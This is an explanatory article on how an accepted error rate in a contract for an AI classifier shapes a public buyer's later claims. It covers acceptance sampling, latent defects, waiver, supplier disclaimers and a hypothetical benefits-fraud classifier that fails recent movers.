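# How a buyer's accepted error rate limits its later claims about AI flaws

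## What an accepted error rate is and who sets it

An accepted error rate is the share of wrong outputs that a buyer, regulator or test authority has said it will tolerate from a product. Armies and factories have long set such rates for ammunition and machine parts. AI systems need them too. A program that has learned from examples to recognise faces or spot false claims will get some cases wrong however well its makers build it, so no supplier could honestly sign a contract that demanded zero errors.

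Suppose a state benefits agency buys a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to flag claims that look fraudulent. The agency agrees to accept an error rate of 5%. The program passes the agency's test, and the agency takes delivery and pays. A year later, its staff find that the program is wrong in 7% of live cases, and that many of the errors affect honest people who have recently moved house. The agency wants to call this a breach of contract. The supplier replies that the agency agreed to accept errors. Much of this dispute depends on what the agency settled, or forgot to settle, before it signed.

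### What "95% accurate" leaves out

A fraud classifier can flag an honest claim (a false positive) or miss a fraudulent one (a false negative). An overall error rate adds the two together, so it can hide how often each occurs, which is what a buyer mostly cares about.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent. A program that never flags anything makes 500 errors, all false negatives, so it is 95% accurate. A second program catches 400 of the 500 frauds but also flags 400 of the 9,500 honest claims. It also makes 500 errors (100 missed frauds and 400 false flags), so it is 95% accurate too. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that a test catches, is zero for the first program and 80% for the second. Specificity, the share of non-cases that a test correctly passes, is 100% for the first and about 96% for the second. An agency that wrote only "95% accurate" into its contract would struggle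 to reject the first program, even though it catches no fraud. The contract would also give the agency no control over the second program's false flags, though half the claims that program flags are honest.

The choice of denominator matters just as much. British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces with live facial recognition and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The error rate was 0.0003% per face scanned, but 100% per alert. London's Metropolitan Police reports the same rate per face from more than three million scans, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, but its cameras led to 962 arrests in a year, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). A buyer who specified errors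 per face scanned could not have distinguished the two deployments by that rate.

Neither figure covers false negatives. The Metropolitan Police's log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), has columns for faces seen, true alerts and false alerts, but none for wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert. It also lists the match threshold, the similarity score at which the software raises an alert, which was 0.64 at the first deployments of the year. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but increases false negatives. After delivery, the buyer often sets the threshold and so partly controls the error rate.

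An error rate also depends on what the program is meant to predict. The statistician James Scott gives the example of a tool that recommends clothing sizes. The "correct size" might be the size a customer buys or the size a customer keeps, and a model can be good at predicting one and poor at predicting the other. Scott points out in *When AI Performance Becomes a Legal Dispute* that a phrase like "accurate recommendations" does not specify a target, a metric, a population or an acceptable error rate. Similarly, Scott (2025) notes in *When Predictive AI Fails in the Wild* that a fraud tool may predict chargebacks (payments that a card issuer reverses) rather than fraud itself.

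Test data can mislead even when everyone agrees on the target. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado, a company that advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing on general-purpose text found 53% accuracy, about the same as chance. The FTC alleged that the model had learned to classify only academic writing, and has since finalized an order barring Workado from advertising accuracy without competent evidence. Workado's customers were consumers, but an agency can also be misled if it accepts a supplier's benchmark without asking where the test cases came from. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, advises developers to pair every accuracy measurement with a realistic test set that represents the expected conditions of use.

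### Acceptance, breach and defects

The quality chapter of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US federal purchases, exists in a codified version, *Part 46*, and a rewritten one, *FAR Overhaul*. Both define acceptance as the act by which an authorised official takes ownership of supplies, or approves services, as performance of the contract. By accepting, the government acknowledges that the goods conform to the contract's quality requirements.

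Officials can also accept goods they know fall short. Under *FAR Overhaul*, the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, should ordinarily reject a product with a serious shortfall but may accept it for reasons such as economy or urgency. The officer needs technical advice that the item is safe and will serve its purpose. If the shortfall is major or critical, the officer must also obtain a price reduction or something else of value, a rare case of a buyer openly putting a price on error.

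Private buyers can accept goods without realizing it. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model sales law that US states have adopted, a buyer accepts goods if it fails to reject them effectively after a reasonable chance to inspect them (New York State Senate, *What Constitutes Acceptance of Goods*, 2014). The buyer must then tell the seller of any breach within a reasonable time and must prove the breach (Nebraska Legislature, *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 2-607*, 1963). This can be difficult for a buyer of AI, because proving a 7% error rate takes a large set of cases with known right answers.

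A breach is any failure to perform a contract according to its terms. The failure need not be intentional, according to New Jersey Courts' *Claims of Breach* (1998), which judges use to instruct juries. If the supplier promised at most 5% errors in live use and delivers 5.5%, it has broken the contract, however hard it tried. But the breach may be minor, in which case the agency can recover money for any measurable harm but must otherwise continue with the contract. A material breach, which affects the purpose of the contract in an important or vital way, lets the other party end it. The law firm Faegre Drinker cites a 2008 federal ruling for a similar test, under which a breach is material if it goes to the essence of the contract.

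Courts drawing that line weigh factors such as how much of the expected benefit the buyer loses, whether money can make up for the loss, and how likely the supplier is to fix the problem. None of these factors is a percentage, but the parties can set one in the contract. New Jersey Courts note that the state's judges will enforce a term that makes a particular breach grounds for termination, so an agency could write that errors above 5% in any quarter entitle it to end the contract. Without such a term, the agency has to persuade a court that two extra errors in every hundred cases defeat the purpose of the purchase, which is hard to do from an overall rate alone.

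A warranty is a supplier's promise about the condition or performance of what it sells. In federal contracts, it mainly gives the buyer the right, for a stated period after acceptance, to have defects corrected. Federal rules do not require a warranty, but they tell contracting officers to consider how hard it would be to detect defects before acceptance. Detecting them is very hard for a system that receives new kinds of cases every month.

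The law also sorts defects by whether the buyer could have found them. A latent defect exists at acceptance but would escape a reasonable inspection. Every other defect present at acceptance is patent. A defect that the government knew about is also patent, even if an ordinary inspection would have missed it, according to contract-board rulings collected by the law firm Cohen Seglias. These definitions developed around welds and castings, and they fit software awkwardly. The agency's trouble with people who have moved house existed at delivery, but whether a reasonable inspection would have found it depends on whether a reasonable inspector would sort test results by how long people have lived at their address.

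### What a test of 200 cases can show

Inspecting every item is often impossible. In an extreme case, the US military could not test every bullet during the Second World War because none would have been left to fire. It used acceptance sampling instead, in which an inspector tests a random sample and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the result. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* stresses that the method is for deciding whether a lot is likely to be acceptable, not for estimating how good it is, a distinction people often forget when they quote test results.

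The simplest plan has two numbers, a sample size and a maximum number of failures. Suppose the benefits agency tests 200 randomly chosen claims and accepts the classifier if it gets 10 or fewer wrong. Ten is 5% of 200, so this looks like a direct test of the 5% rate. If the classifier's true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of exactly k errors is C(200, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(200 − k), where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 200. The chance of acceptance is the sum of these probabilities for k from 0 to 10.

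| True error rate | Chance of acceptance | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| 6% | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| 8% | 6.9% | 93.1% |

A product that errs in exactly 5% of cases, as its supplier promised, fails this test about four times in ten. One that errs in 6% of cases, breaking the promise, passes about a third of the time, and one that errs in 8% passes about one time in fourteen. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* calls the chance of rejecting a good lot the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. Larger samples reduce both risks but cannot eliminate them.

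Much of the trouble comes from using one number to mean both "good enough" and "too bad". Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, a guide for US military testers, shows that with a single pass mark, the risk of failing a good system and the risk of passing a bad one add up to 100%, so lowering one raises the other. In his example, a system must succeed 90% of the time, and testers want firm evidence of this from 50 trials, so they can allow only one failure. A system that fails just 5% of the time, half the permitted rate, would have a 28% chance of passing.

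Truett's remedy is to name two rates, one that should pass and one that should fail. The agency's plan is rather good by that standard. If the agency wants 3% to pass and 8% to fail, the supplier's risk is 4.0% and the agency's is 6.9%, both within the limits he recommends. At an error rate of 5%, however, the same 200 cases are not much better than a coin toss.

Ten errors in 200 are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from under 3% to about 9%, using a standard 95% confidence interval. If the agency finds 7% errors a year later, the classifier may have got worse, the claims may have changed, or the true rate may have been 7% all along and the test result lower by chance. The agency's position depends on whether the contract made 5% a threshold for passing the acceptance test or a promise about live use. If it was only a threshold, the supplier can point out that the classifier met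 it.

Truett adds that the mathematics holds only for a task that the system repeats under the same conditions, because every trial must come from the same population. This limit is directly relevant to AI, since a year of benefit claims from every sort of household does not closely meet that condition.

### The buyer, the regulator and the tester

Three kinds of official pass judgment on error rates, and their powers differ a good deal once a system fails.

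A contracting officer spends public money and makes the government a party to the contract. Under *52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (1996), the standard inspection clause for fixed-price federal purchases of goods, the government can reject a product that does not conform or require the supplier to correct it. If the supplier does not promptly fix the problem, the government can have someone else do the work at the supplier's expense or terminate the contract for default. Once the government accepts the product, it loses most of these rights, except in cases such as latent defects and fraud. In such cases, the officer can still demand a free repair or a partial refund.

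A medical regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears devices for sale rather than buying them. For a diagnostic program, the evidence it reviews usually includes sensitivity and specificity. If the device later does harm, the FDA can investigate, and in serious cases it can order the manufacturer to stop distribution and recall the product. If a device poses an unreasonable risk of substantial harm and certain other conditions are met, the FDA can also order the manufacturer to repair it, replace it or refund its price. These powers come from statute, so they do not depend on what any buyer agreed. A hospital that wants to sue for breach must rely on its own contract, and the error rate it agreed to may differ from the one the regulator saw. Fault reporting is also separate. Federal buyers must leave their usual clause on reporting faulty items out of contracts for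 medical devices that already fall under the FDA's reporting rules.

A military test authority evaluates systems but does not buy or license them. In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational tests, which are trials with ordinary users under realistic conditions, and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress. Other officials decide whether to buy and field the system. In keeping with this division, Truett advises testers to set out costs and risks for leaders to weigh. If a fielded system fails, the test authority can report the failure and press for more testing, but only the contracting side can bring a claim against the supplier. A frank test report can even help the supplier contest that claim, by proving that the government knew about the flaw when it took delivery.

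The benefits agency and its supplier could each find respectable support for its position. The suppliers' view is that errors within the agreed rate are part of the bargain, and a buyer who wanted fewer should have paid for fewer. The buyers' view is that passing a test does not excuse failures that the test could not reveal or failures that break the law. A third view is that a single overall rate is the wrong test because it can hide failures concentrated in one group. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework* quotes NIST guidance that leans toward this view by recommending that results be broken down by race, age, gender and region. The dispute is over whether acceptance ends the buyer's claim, whether knowing about a flaw ends it, and whether a 5% tolerance across all claimants also covers a much higher rate among those who have just moved house.

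## The suppliers' view: errors within the agreed rate are not breaches

The supplier of the fraud classifier would argue that the agency agreed to buy a program that gets up to 5% of claims wrong. On 10,000 claims, that allows up to 500 errors, which both sides expected when they signed. If the agency treats any one of those errors as a breach, it is demanding a more accurate program than the one it ordered.

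Suppliers have good reason to insist that errors within the agreed rate are not breaches. If a program gets 5% of claims wrong and its errors are independent, it has a 36% chance of getting 20 claims in a row right and about one chance in 28,500 of getting 200 in a row right. So a supplier can promise an error rate, but not that any particular claim will come out right.

The price also reflects the agreed error rate. Suppose the supplier quoted $1 million for a 5% error rate and $1.6 million for 2.5%, because the more accurate program needs more training cases and more expert checking, and the agency chose the cheaper one. If each error costs the agency $400 in staff time and it could recover that from the supplier, it would receive $200,000 for every 10,000 claims. After 30,000 claims, it would have recovered the whole $600,000 it saved by choosing the less accurate program. Suppliers would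 soon raise their prices to cover that risk for all buyers, including those who can accept a 5% error rate.

This argument covers errors only up to the agreed rate. If the contract promised 5% in live use and the program errs in 7% of cases, 200 of the 700 errors in 10,000 claims are excess, but nobody can tell which 200. The agency would have to base its claim on the average loss, here $80,000, and the supplier could reply that the excess errors were the ones that cost the least. The contract could avoid this dispute by setting a fixed sum for each excess error.

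### Specifications and pilots

US sales law gives the bargain argument some support. A seller of goods usually makes unwritten promises, called implied warranties. One is that the goods are fit for their ordinary use (merchantability). Another, which arises when the buyer relies on the seller's judgment, is that they suit the buyer's particular purpose. According to the official commentary on the Uniform Commercial Code, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, a buyer who supplies precise and complete specifications normally has neither warranty unless it is consistent with those specifications. The buyer is not relying on the seller's judgment, and the seller's express promise to meet the specifications overrides any conflicting promise of merchantability.

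However, "95% accurate", which even a program that never flags a claim can satisfy, is a long way from a precise and complete specification. The agency could still argue that such a program is unfit for the ordinary purpose of detecting fraud, since nothing in the 95% figure conflicts with a duty to catch some. A supplier that wants the contract alone to define conformity should therefore want a detailed specification as much as the buyer does. (The Code's sales rules cover goods, so a program sold as an online service may fall outside them.)

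Suppliers can also point to paragraph (3)(b) of the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-316*, which has the Code's standard wording. Under that paragraph, a buyer that has examined the goods or a sample as fully as it wished before entering into the contract, or has refused to, has no implied warranty against defects that an examination should have revealed.

The agency tested its classifier only after signing. The commentary distinguishes an examination before the contract from an inspection before acceptance, so the agency's 200-claim acceptance test does not trigger the rule, though a pilot before signing would. A buyer who skips a pilot has not "refused" one unless the seller first demanded that the buyer examine the goods fully.

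How much a pilot should reveal depends on the buyer's skill and on how such goods are usually examined. Under the commentary, professional buyers are held to what a professional in the field ought to notice, and other buyers to what a layman would. If 5% of claims are fraudulent, a pilot of 200 claims would contain about ten frauds, and any buyer should notice if the program flagged none of them. A fault that affects one claim in 1,000 would have only an 18% chance of appearing in that pilot, so it would be harsh to say that the pilot should have revealed it.

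The rule removes only implied warranties. If the supplier offers a pilot but also states an error rate, and the agency makes clear that it is relying on that statement, the statement becomes an express warranty that the pilot does not cancel. The commentary is more favorable to suppliers when the buyer has discovered a defect. If the buyer then uses the goods anyway, a court may attribute the resulting losses to the buyer's own conduct. An agency that learns about the errors affecting people who have moved house but keeps running the classifier weakens its claim for later errors of the same kind.

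### When the buyer designed the flaw

Suppliers can also draw a defence from *United States v. Spearin*, a 1918 U.S. Supreme Court case. A contractor had agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard. He followed the government's plans for where and how to rebuild a sewer that crossed the site, and the government accepted the sewer. About a year later, it burst during heavy rain at high tide and flooded the excavation. A dam in a connecting sewer, which neither side had known about, had diverted water into the new one.

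Restoring the sewer would have cost an estimated $3,875. The government insisted that the contractor was responsible for the problem, he refused to continue, and the Navy cancelled the contract. The court held that a contractor who must follow the owner's plans is not responsible for defects in them, and it upheld a judgment of $141,180.86 in his favour. Clauses requiring him to examine the site and check the plans did not make him responsible for those defects.

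Later courts have limited this protection to design specifications, which tell the contractor how to do the work and allow no deviation. Performance specifications state a result and leave the method to the contractor. Chief Judge Moore (2025), in *Sheffield Korte Joint Venture v. Secretary of the Army*, treated the contractor's degree of discretion as a key factor in telling the two apart. The builder in that case had priced an Army Reserve centre using concept drawings that, it said, showed a centralised stormwater system. Maryland required a decentralised one, which cost more. The builder asked for $1.8 million and lost because it had broad discretion over the design. It also had to repay $418,406 that the Army Corps of Engineers had already paid it.

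In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, the builder's lawyer, Wilson (2025), asked the Supreme Court to hold the government responsible for any erroneous design information that a contractor reasonably relies on. The court declined to hear the case in January 2026. Goo (2026), a construction lawyer, expects the government to argue more often that disputed requirements are performance specifications.

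A single contract can contain both design and performance specifications. In *Balfour Beatty Construction, LLC v. GSA*, Judge Hughes (2025) considered a utilities plant whose drawings required the builder to match existing foundations, which were 18 inches thick. The new slab had to be between 43 and 53 inches thick. The court treated the foundation drawing as a design specification, so the government had impliedly warranted it. The ventilation requirements were a performance specification, and the builder bore the extra cost of meeting them. Both of these 2025 rulings apply a distinction that the courts settled decades ago, though neither is a binding precedent.

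A limit of 5% errors is a performance specification, so *Spearin* does not help a supplier that chooses the data, the model and the decision threshold. It may help if the agency orders the supplier to train only on the agency's past fraud decisions, to use a named model, or to flag every claim above a fixed score. Suppose the agency's past decisions wrongly treated a change of address as a sign of fraud. A classifier trained on them would flag honest people who had moved, and the supplier could fairly argue that the agency's instructions caused the flaw. Under the reasoning in *Spearin*, a general clause requiring the supplier to check the data would not make it responsible for that flaw. But if the supplier was free to correct the data or add to it, *Sheffield Korte* suggests that it would lose the defence.

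This carries building law over to software by analogy, and a judge might hesitate to go so far. *Spearin* also has little to do with tolerance as such. It could excuse a supplier whose program errs in 12% of cases because of the agency's instructions, whereas the bargain argument stops at 5%. (A related rule, the government contractor defence, concerns claims by injured outsiders rather than by the buyer.)

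### How a buyer's conduct can kill a requirement

A buyer can also lose a right by not using it. *Gresham v. United States* (Court of Claims, 1972) is an unusually clear example. A Kansas City manufacturer had sold the US military thousands of dishwashing machines when a new federal specification required each machine to have an automatic detergent dispenser. The manufacturer thought this was a drafting mistake and wrote repeatedly to ask, but never got a clear answer. It twice included the cost of dispensers in its bids, lost both times, and then left the dispensers out.

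Government inspectors noticed the missing dispenser, asked about it and approved the machines anyway. The contracting officer approved sample machines and manuals that lacked it. In 1968 an auditor questioned the omission, and the contracting officer ordered dispensers for all machines under six current contracts. He also demanded $39,800 back, $100 for each of the 398 machines the government had already taken.

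The manufacturer won on both points. Judge Nichols had no doubt that the specification required dispensers, or that the manufacturer had understood this. But he held that a requirement "becomes dead" if the party it benefits knowingly fails to enforce it for so long that the other side reasonably believes it no longer applies. The contracting officer knew about the missing part or should have known. Nichols added that the omission was not a latent defect, since a dispenser would have been obvious on the outside of the machine.

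Contract boards still apply this rule. *Has the Government "Waived" Goodbye to Strict Compliance with Your Contract Specifications?*, by the law firm Cohen Seglias, describes a 2017 case in which the Army Corps of Engineers watched a contractor use a levee for access instead of building the temporary bridges in its contract. The Corps said nothing for four months and kept paying. It could not later recover the roughly $40,000 the contractor saved.

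In *Appeals of Buck Town Contractors & Co*, Administrative Judge D'Alessandris of the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals decided a dispute over a hurricane levee in Louisiana. The contractor had laid reinforcing fabric with overlaps in a direction the specification prohibited. Army Corps of Engineers inspectors reported full compliance day after day, Corps staff photographed the work, and the project engineer authorised the contractor to bury it. When the Corps later ordered a rebuild, the contractor claimed $2.9 million. According to EJCDC's *Contractor's Entitlement to Additional Compensation for Remedying Defects*, the board found that the Corps had waived the requirement because the contracting officer knew, or should have known, about the well-documented deviations.

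The same contractor lost a second claim. PubKGroup reports that the contractor's replacement fabric had failed strength tests, and that it argued the two layers met the specification on average. A classifier supplier that hopes to offset a bad month with a good one would be wise to get a longer measuring period into the contract first.

Inspectors' silence does not always waive a contract requirement, however. ConstructionRisk's *No equitable relief for contractor that failed to comply with specifications* (2020) reports that the Corps' inspectors failed to stop wiring work that departed from the contract's conduit requirements. A more senior inspector then spotted the problem, and the board allowed the government to insist on replacement because the inspectors' inaction was not a waiver. It seems to matter a good deal whether someone with authority over the contract knew, or should have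 known, about the departure.

Suppose the supplier's monthly reports show 7% errors for a year, and the agency's contracting officer reads each report and approves each invoice. The supplier could reasonably argue that the 5% limit no longer applies. It would also need to show that it relied on the agency's conduct, which ConsensusDocs (2020) lists among the elements of waiver. A classifier supplier might show that it had cut its renewal fee or cancelled planned retraining, just as the dishwasher manufacturer had left dispensers out of its prices.

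The agency could probably restore the limit for the future by giving notice. In one case, the government had accepted bowls from the same mould under many earlier orders, then demanded strict compliance. The GSBCA, a contract appeals board for civilian purchases, objected to the demand because the government had given no prior notice.

Waiving the 5% limit may not give up a claim about what caused the errors. Suppose the supplier had promised to update the program's address records every month and forgot, causing the 200 excess errors. The agency knew the number of errors but not the cause. By paying, it may have given up the 5% limit, but it is hard to see how it knowingly gave up a separate promise about address records. Unlike a missing dispenser, which anyone looking at the machine can see, outdated records inside a classifier are not visible.

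The supplier's best reply is that the agency should have known about the pattern, and this has some force if an hour's work on logs the agency already had would have exposed it. Still, Nichols attributed knowledge to a contracting officer whose inspectors had seen that the part was missing and who had approved papers showing this. Holding a large file of unexamined results is much weaker evidence of knowledge.

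### Disclaimers and duties to review

AI suppliers increasingly try to settle these questions in the contract. EM Law (2026), a British law firm, describes typical clauses in which the supplier does not promise that the software is free of errors, meets the customer's requirements or produces accurate outputs. The customer acknowledges that outputs are not fully accurate and takes sole responsibility for checking them. The supplier also excludes liability for losses caused by the customer's data.

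Under English law, such an acknowledgment can create a contractual estoppel, which stops a party who agreed that something was true from later arguing in court that it was false. A customer who accepted that some outputs would be wrong might therefore be unable to sue over wrong outputs. EM Law cautions that a general disclaimer may not be specific enough to cover a particular failure. Even between businesses, it may fail the reasonableness test in the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. Under the American rules, a disclaimer has no effect where it contradicts an express warranty, according to commentary published by the Hawaii State Legislature, so a supplier that promises at most 5% errors on one page cannot disclaim all accuracy on another.

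A blanket disclaimer is also hard to reconcile with the suppliers' best argument, which is that 500 errors should be tolerated because the parties agreed on an error rate and set the price accordingly. If the supplier promises no level of accuracy, error rates of 5% and 50% are equally within the bargain, and the buyer cannot tell what it paid for.

*AI Deliverables and Liability*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports vendors' arguments that AI outputs are probabilistic and shaped by customers' own inputs, and that unlimited liability is out of proportion to the fees. The firm finds that broad disclaimers remain common for standardised AI products but are under growing pressure where AI performs important work. Customers increasingly ask for measurable accuracy standards and real remedies. The firm suggests a compromise in which the vendor is responsible for meeting the specifications and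 acceptance criteria, and the customer for its data, its modifications and any decision it makes without an agreed review.

Markham (2026), in *Procuring Trust*, similarly advises public buyers to write down acceptable error levels where relevant, run acceptance tests that reflect real use, and match liability to control. Under that approach, a customer that controls the data and the fine-tuning (further training for its own purposes) should carry more of the risk. This resembles the idea behind *Spearin*, except that the parties agree on the allocation of risk in advance instead of leaving a court to infer it.

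A duty to review can move most of the cost of error back to the buyer. In the earlier example, a classifier flags 800 of 10,000 claims, 400 of them honest. At 15 minutes each, checking the flagged claims takes 200 hours, which an agency might well accept. Checking every output takes 2,500 hours and leaves little reason to buy the program. If the agency reviews only the flagged claims, it can clear the honest claimants but won't find the frauds that the program missed. The contract therefore needs to specify which outputs the agency must review, because under terms like those Morgan Lewis describes, a buyer that skips an agreed review can lose its claim.

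## The buyers' view: passing a test does not excuse hidden or unlawful failures

The benefits agency would answer that it tested 200 claims to decide whether to take delivery, and never agreed to accept flaws the test did not reveal. A classifier that errs in 8% of cases will occasionally pass such a test. If the supplier promised no more than 5% errors in live use, a lucky sample is a poor reason to release it from that promise.

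The contract may also contain promises that the test did not cover. For example, the supplier might have agreed to train the program on representative claims or to obey discrimination law, and a score of 190 out of 200 is no evidence that it did either.

Federal purchasing rules give this argument some support. *FAR Overhaul* treats an item as complex if its quality is not wholly visible in the finished product and only measurements and tests along the way can show that it conforms. A program that learned its rules from examples fits that description well. Under *52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price*, the supplier must inspect its own product and offer only what it has found to conform. The government may review the supplier's inspection system, but the supplier's obligations are the same either way. A supplier therefore cannot easily argue that finding faults was the buyer's job.

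### How acceptance becomes final

If a product passes a government test but someone finds a fault before the contracting officer accepts it, the supplier is still responsible. The government does not always lose its right to reject by deciding slowly. PubKGroup's *Courts, Boards, & GAO* reports a board ruling that an agency's delay in rejecting nonconforming goods did not automatically amount to acceptance. However, *FAR Overhaul* warns officers that the law may infer acceptance if they reject too late.

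Once the officer accepts the product, the same clause favours the supplier. Paragraph (k) makes acceptance conclusive, which means that the government can no longer complain that the product fails to conform. There are four exceptions:

- Latent defects.
- Fraud, such as inventing test results. (The False Claims Act offers a separate route, on which the government must also show that the misstatement was material to its decision to pay.)
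- Gross mistakes amounting to fraud, which are errors so serious that the law treats them like fraud even without proof that the supplier meant to deceive. A supplier that measured accuracy on its own training data and reported the result as an independent test might fall under this heading.
- Anything the contract provides otherwise, most often a warranty.

If an exception applies and the supplier fails to make the repair or refund the officer demands, the government can have someone else do the work at the supplier's expense. It must first give the supplier written notice and 10 days to comply, or longer if the officer agrees.

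The recent rewrite of the federal rules has not changed this wording so far. As of March 2026, the codified clause is still dated August 1996. The Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 46 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2025) contains the same sentence. That document is a copy of the interim text that agencies can use in place of the codified rules. Virtually all federal agencies have adopted these interim texts, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

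Permanent rules are still pending. The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, proposed new versions of 20 parts in June 2026 and 16 more in September. Part 46, on quality, is not on the June list published by the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026) or on Wiley's September list. In *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), Wiley expected the last set before the end of the year and noted that some proposals go further than the interim texts. It is worth checking the wording again before signing a contract in 2027.

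Many AI purchases will fall under other terms. A state agency's own contract may or may not copy the federal clause, and federal purchases of commercial products follow a separate part of the regulation. In an older copy of the FAR, the clause for fixed-price services does not make acceptance conclusive. The government can require the supplier to perform the service again or, if that would not fix the problem, can reduce the price. These remedies would suit the buyer of a classifier that runs as a monthly online service, although the buyer can still waive its rights by continuing to pay for bad months.

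### What the government must prove

The government has the burden of showing that its acceptance was not conclusive. To do so because of a latent defect, it must establish five things, according to rulings in Cohen Seglias' *Latent Defects* and two decisions discussed below:

1. The product departs from a requirement of the contract, measured in the way the contract prescribes.
2. The defect existed when the government accepted the product.
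3. The government did not know about it.
4. Reasonable care, including any ordinary test, would not have revealed it. Skipping an ordinary test does not make a defect latent.
5. The government revoked its acceptance within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect, or could have discovered it with ordinary diligence.

The Army lost a case over a fatal helicopter crash because it had to prove its claim by the contract's own measure. In April 1985, a Black Hawk crashed, killing everyone on board. Investigators found that a spindle, a part that attaches a rotor blade, had fractured. The production contracts required a fatigue life of 10,000 hours, calculated by a method that the manufacturer, Sikorsky, had developed and the Army had approved. That method did not account for the pounding that occurs when slow-turning blades droop onto their supports. After the crash, Sikorsky tested 31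 spindles under conditions that included this pounding. The government argued that the results proved the spindles defective and demanded $49.5 million.

The Court of Federal Claims (1992) ruled for Sikorsky. The spindles met the 10,000-hour requirement by the agreed method, and the government could not impose a stricter test later. The Army had also kept accepting spindles after Sikorsky reported a life of only 6,700 hours under a tougher method, so it already knew about the alleged defect when it accepted those spindles. The court also found that the contracts gave the government no remedy for a design defect after acceptance.

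### A classifier that passes overall but fails one group

Suppose that 400 of every 10,000 claims come from people who moved house in the past year. The classifier gets 160 of those claims wrong (40%) and 336 of the other 9,600 wrong (3.5%). It makes 496 errors in all, or 4.96%, which is within the agreed 5%.

If the contract sets only an overall error rate, the Black Hawk ruling suggests that the agency will lose before anyone considers whether the fault was hidden, because the program meets that rate and so has no defect in law. The agency would need to rely on another promise, such as a duty to train on representative claims or a limit on the error rate in each large group of claimants. This is the weakest point in the buyers' view, though careful drafting can largely fix it.

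If the contract does limit errors in each large group, the agency must still show that the fault existed at acceptance. This is easier with software than with metal, because the agency can rerun the accepted version on claims from before delivery. But the agency needs a copy of that version, and if the supplier hosts the program and retrains it every month, the supplier may hold the only one. If the errors began because the agency redesigned its address form after delivery, the fault did not exist at acceptance and the latent defect exception does not help the agency.

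Who held the data largely determines whether a reasonable inspection would have found the fault. If the agency's own records show when each claimant last moved, comparing the error rates might take an afternoon. Cohen Seglias describes a case in which a board treated the wrong metal as a patent defect because the government had a laboratory readily available. It describes another in which the wrong grade of steel was a patent defect because a glance at the certifications would have revealed it. An agency that received a results file with a column for length of residence could lose for the same reason, even if nobody opened the file, because a defect can be patent without the buyer knowing about it.

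The agency's position is much better if only the supplier had the data. In a case about wall panels, the supplier had stated on its invoice and in conversation that the panels met a fire-resistance requirement. A testing facility was available, but the board found that the government had acted reasonably in not using it, so the defect was latent. A classifier supplier would be in a similar position if it broke down its results by length of residence, withheld the breakdown and assured the agency that the program worked for everyone. It might also face a fraud claim. The supplier could reply that the inspection clause entitles the government to see its test records and that the agency never asked, but that reply looks rather weak after an express assurance.

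Boards do not expect a buyer to check everything. Sixteen undersized bolts among the 11,967 in a structure were a latent defect because a visual inspection was reasonable in the circumstances, even though the torque-wrench inspection specified in the contract would easily have found them. But faulty dimensions in 385 pins were a patent defect because a random sample could have exposed them.

The agency's 200-claim test falls between the bolts and the pins. It would include about eight claims from recent movers. At a 40% error rate, there is a 68% chance that the program gets at least three of those eight wrong. But if the program erred in 5% of cases for everybody, and an inspector divided the 200 claims into 25 groups of eight, there would still be roughly one chance in seven that at least one group contained three or more errors. A reasonable inspector could therefore have seen the cluster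 and put it down to luck. The agency would struggle to explain away the same pattern in 10,000 past claims in its own database.

Setting a limit for each group has a drawback for the buyer, because boards expect the government to test more when a contract is more specific. In a dispute over 456 steam cleaners, the contractor had not used a noncorroding pump. The contracting officer argued that a normal inspection does not include taking a cleaner apart. The board held that the defect was patent because a government that specifies a component's properties presumably has some way to check them. An agency that writes a limit for recent movers into its contract should therefore test against that limit before acceptance.

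Buyers are more likely to succeed when a fault appears only with use. Some sealed clutches had defects that often could have been found only by running the clutches continuously beyond their required 500-hour service life. A board found the defects latent because such a test would have destroyed the clutches. Errors that surface only when claimants win their appeals, months after delivery, might also count as latent.

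No court or contract board appears to have decided how these rules apply to an AI system that passes overall but fails one group. Lawyers on both sides would have to argue by analogy from cases about bolts, clutches and wall panels.

### Thermal sights: a claim lost through delay

A buyer who acts too slowly can lose even when the latent defect is real. In *Appeal of Raytheon Company*, Administrative Judge Melnick (2020) considered thermal sights that the US Army had bought for armoured vehicles it meant to resell to the Saudi military. Raytheon had proposed a two-year warranty to repair or replace faulty sights. The Army got a price for a shorter warranty but bought neither. It settled for a cheaper clause that required Raytheon to investigate reported failures and propose corrective action, but not to pay for repairs.

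The Army accepted the last of the sights in July 2013. Between February 2012 and October 2015, the company that built the vehicles filed 73 reports of problems ranging from scratches and missing hardware to failed transistors. The contracting officer did not write to Raytheon seeking compensation until December 2017. In August 2018, the Army demanded a total of $6.3 million for poor quality and late delivery.

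The Army lost the quality claim without a trial. Because it had no warranty, it had to rely on the inspection clause and prove that its acceptance was not conclusive. It argued that the faults were latent because they were found during installation, and that sending sights back to Raytheon had revoked its acceptance. Melnick found that the Army was only using the reporting clause when it returned sights for examination. The government never stated in its letters that it was revoking acceptance because of latent defects, and even if one of the letters had counted as a revocation, it would have come too late.

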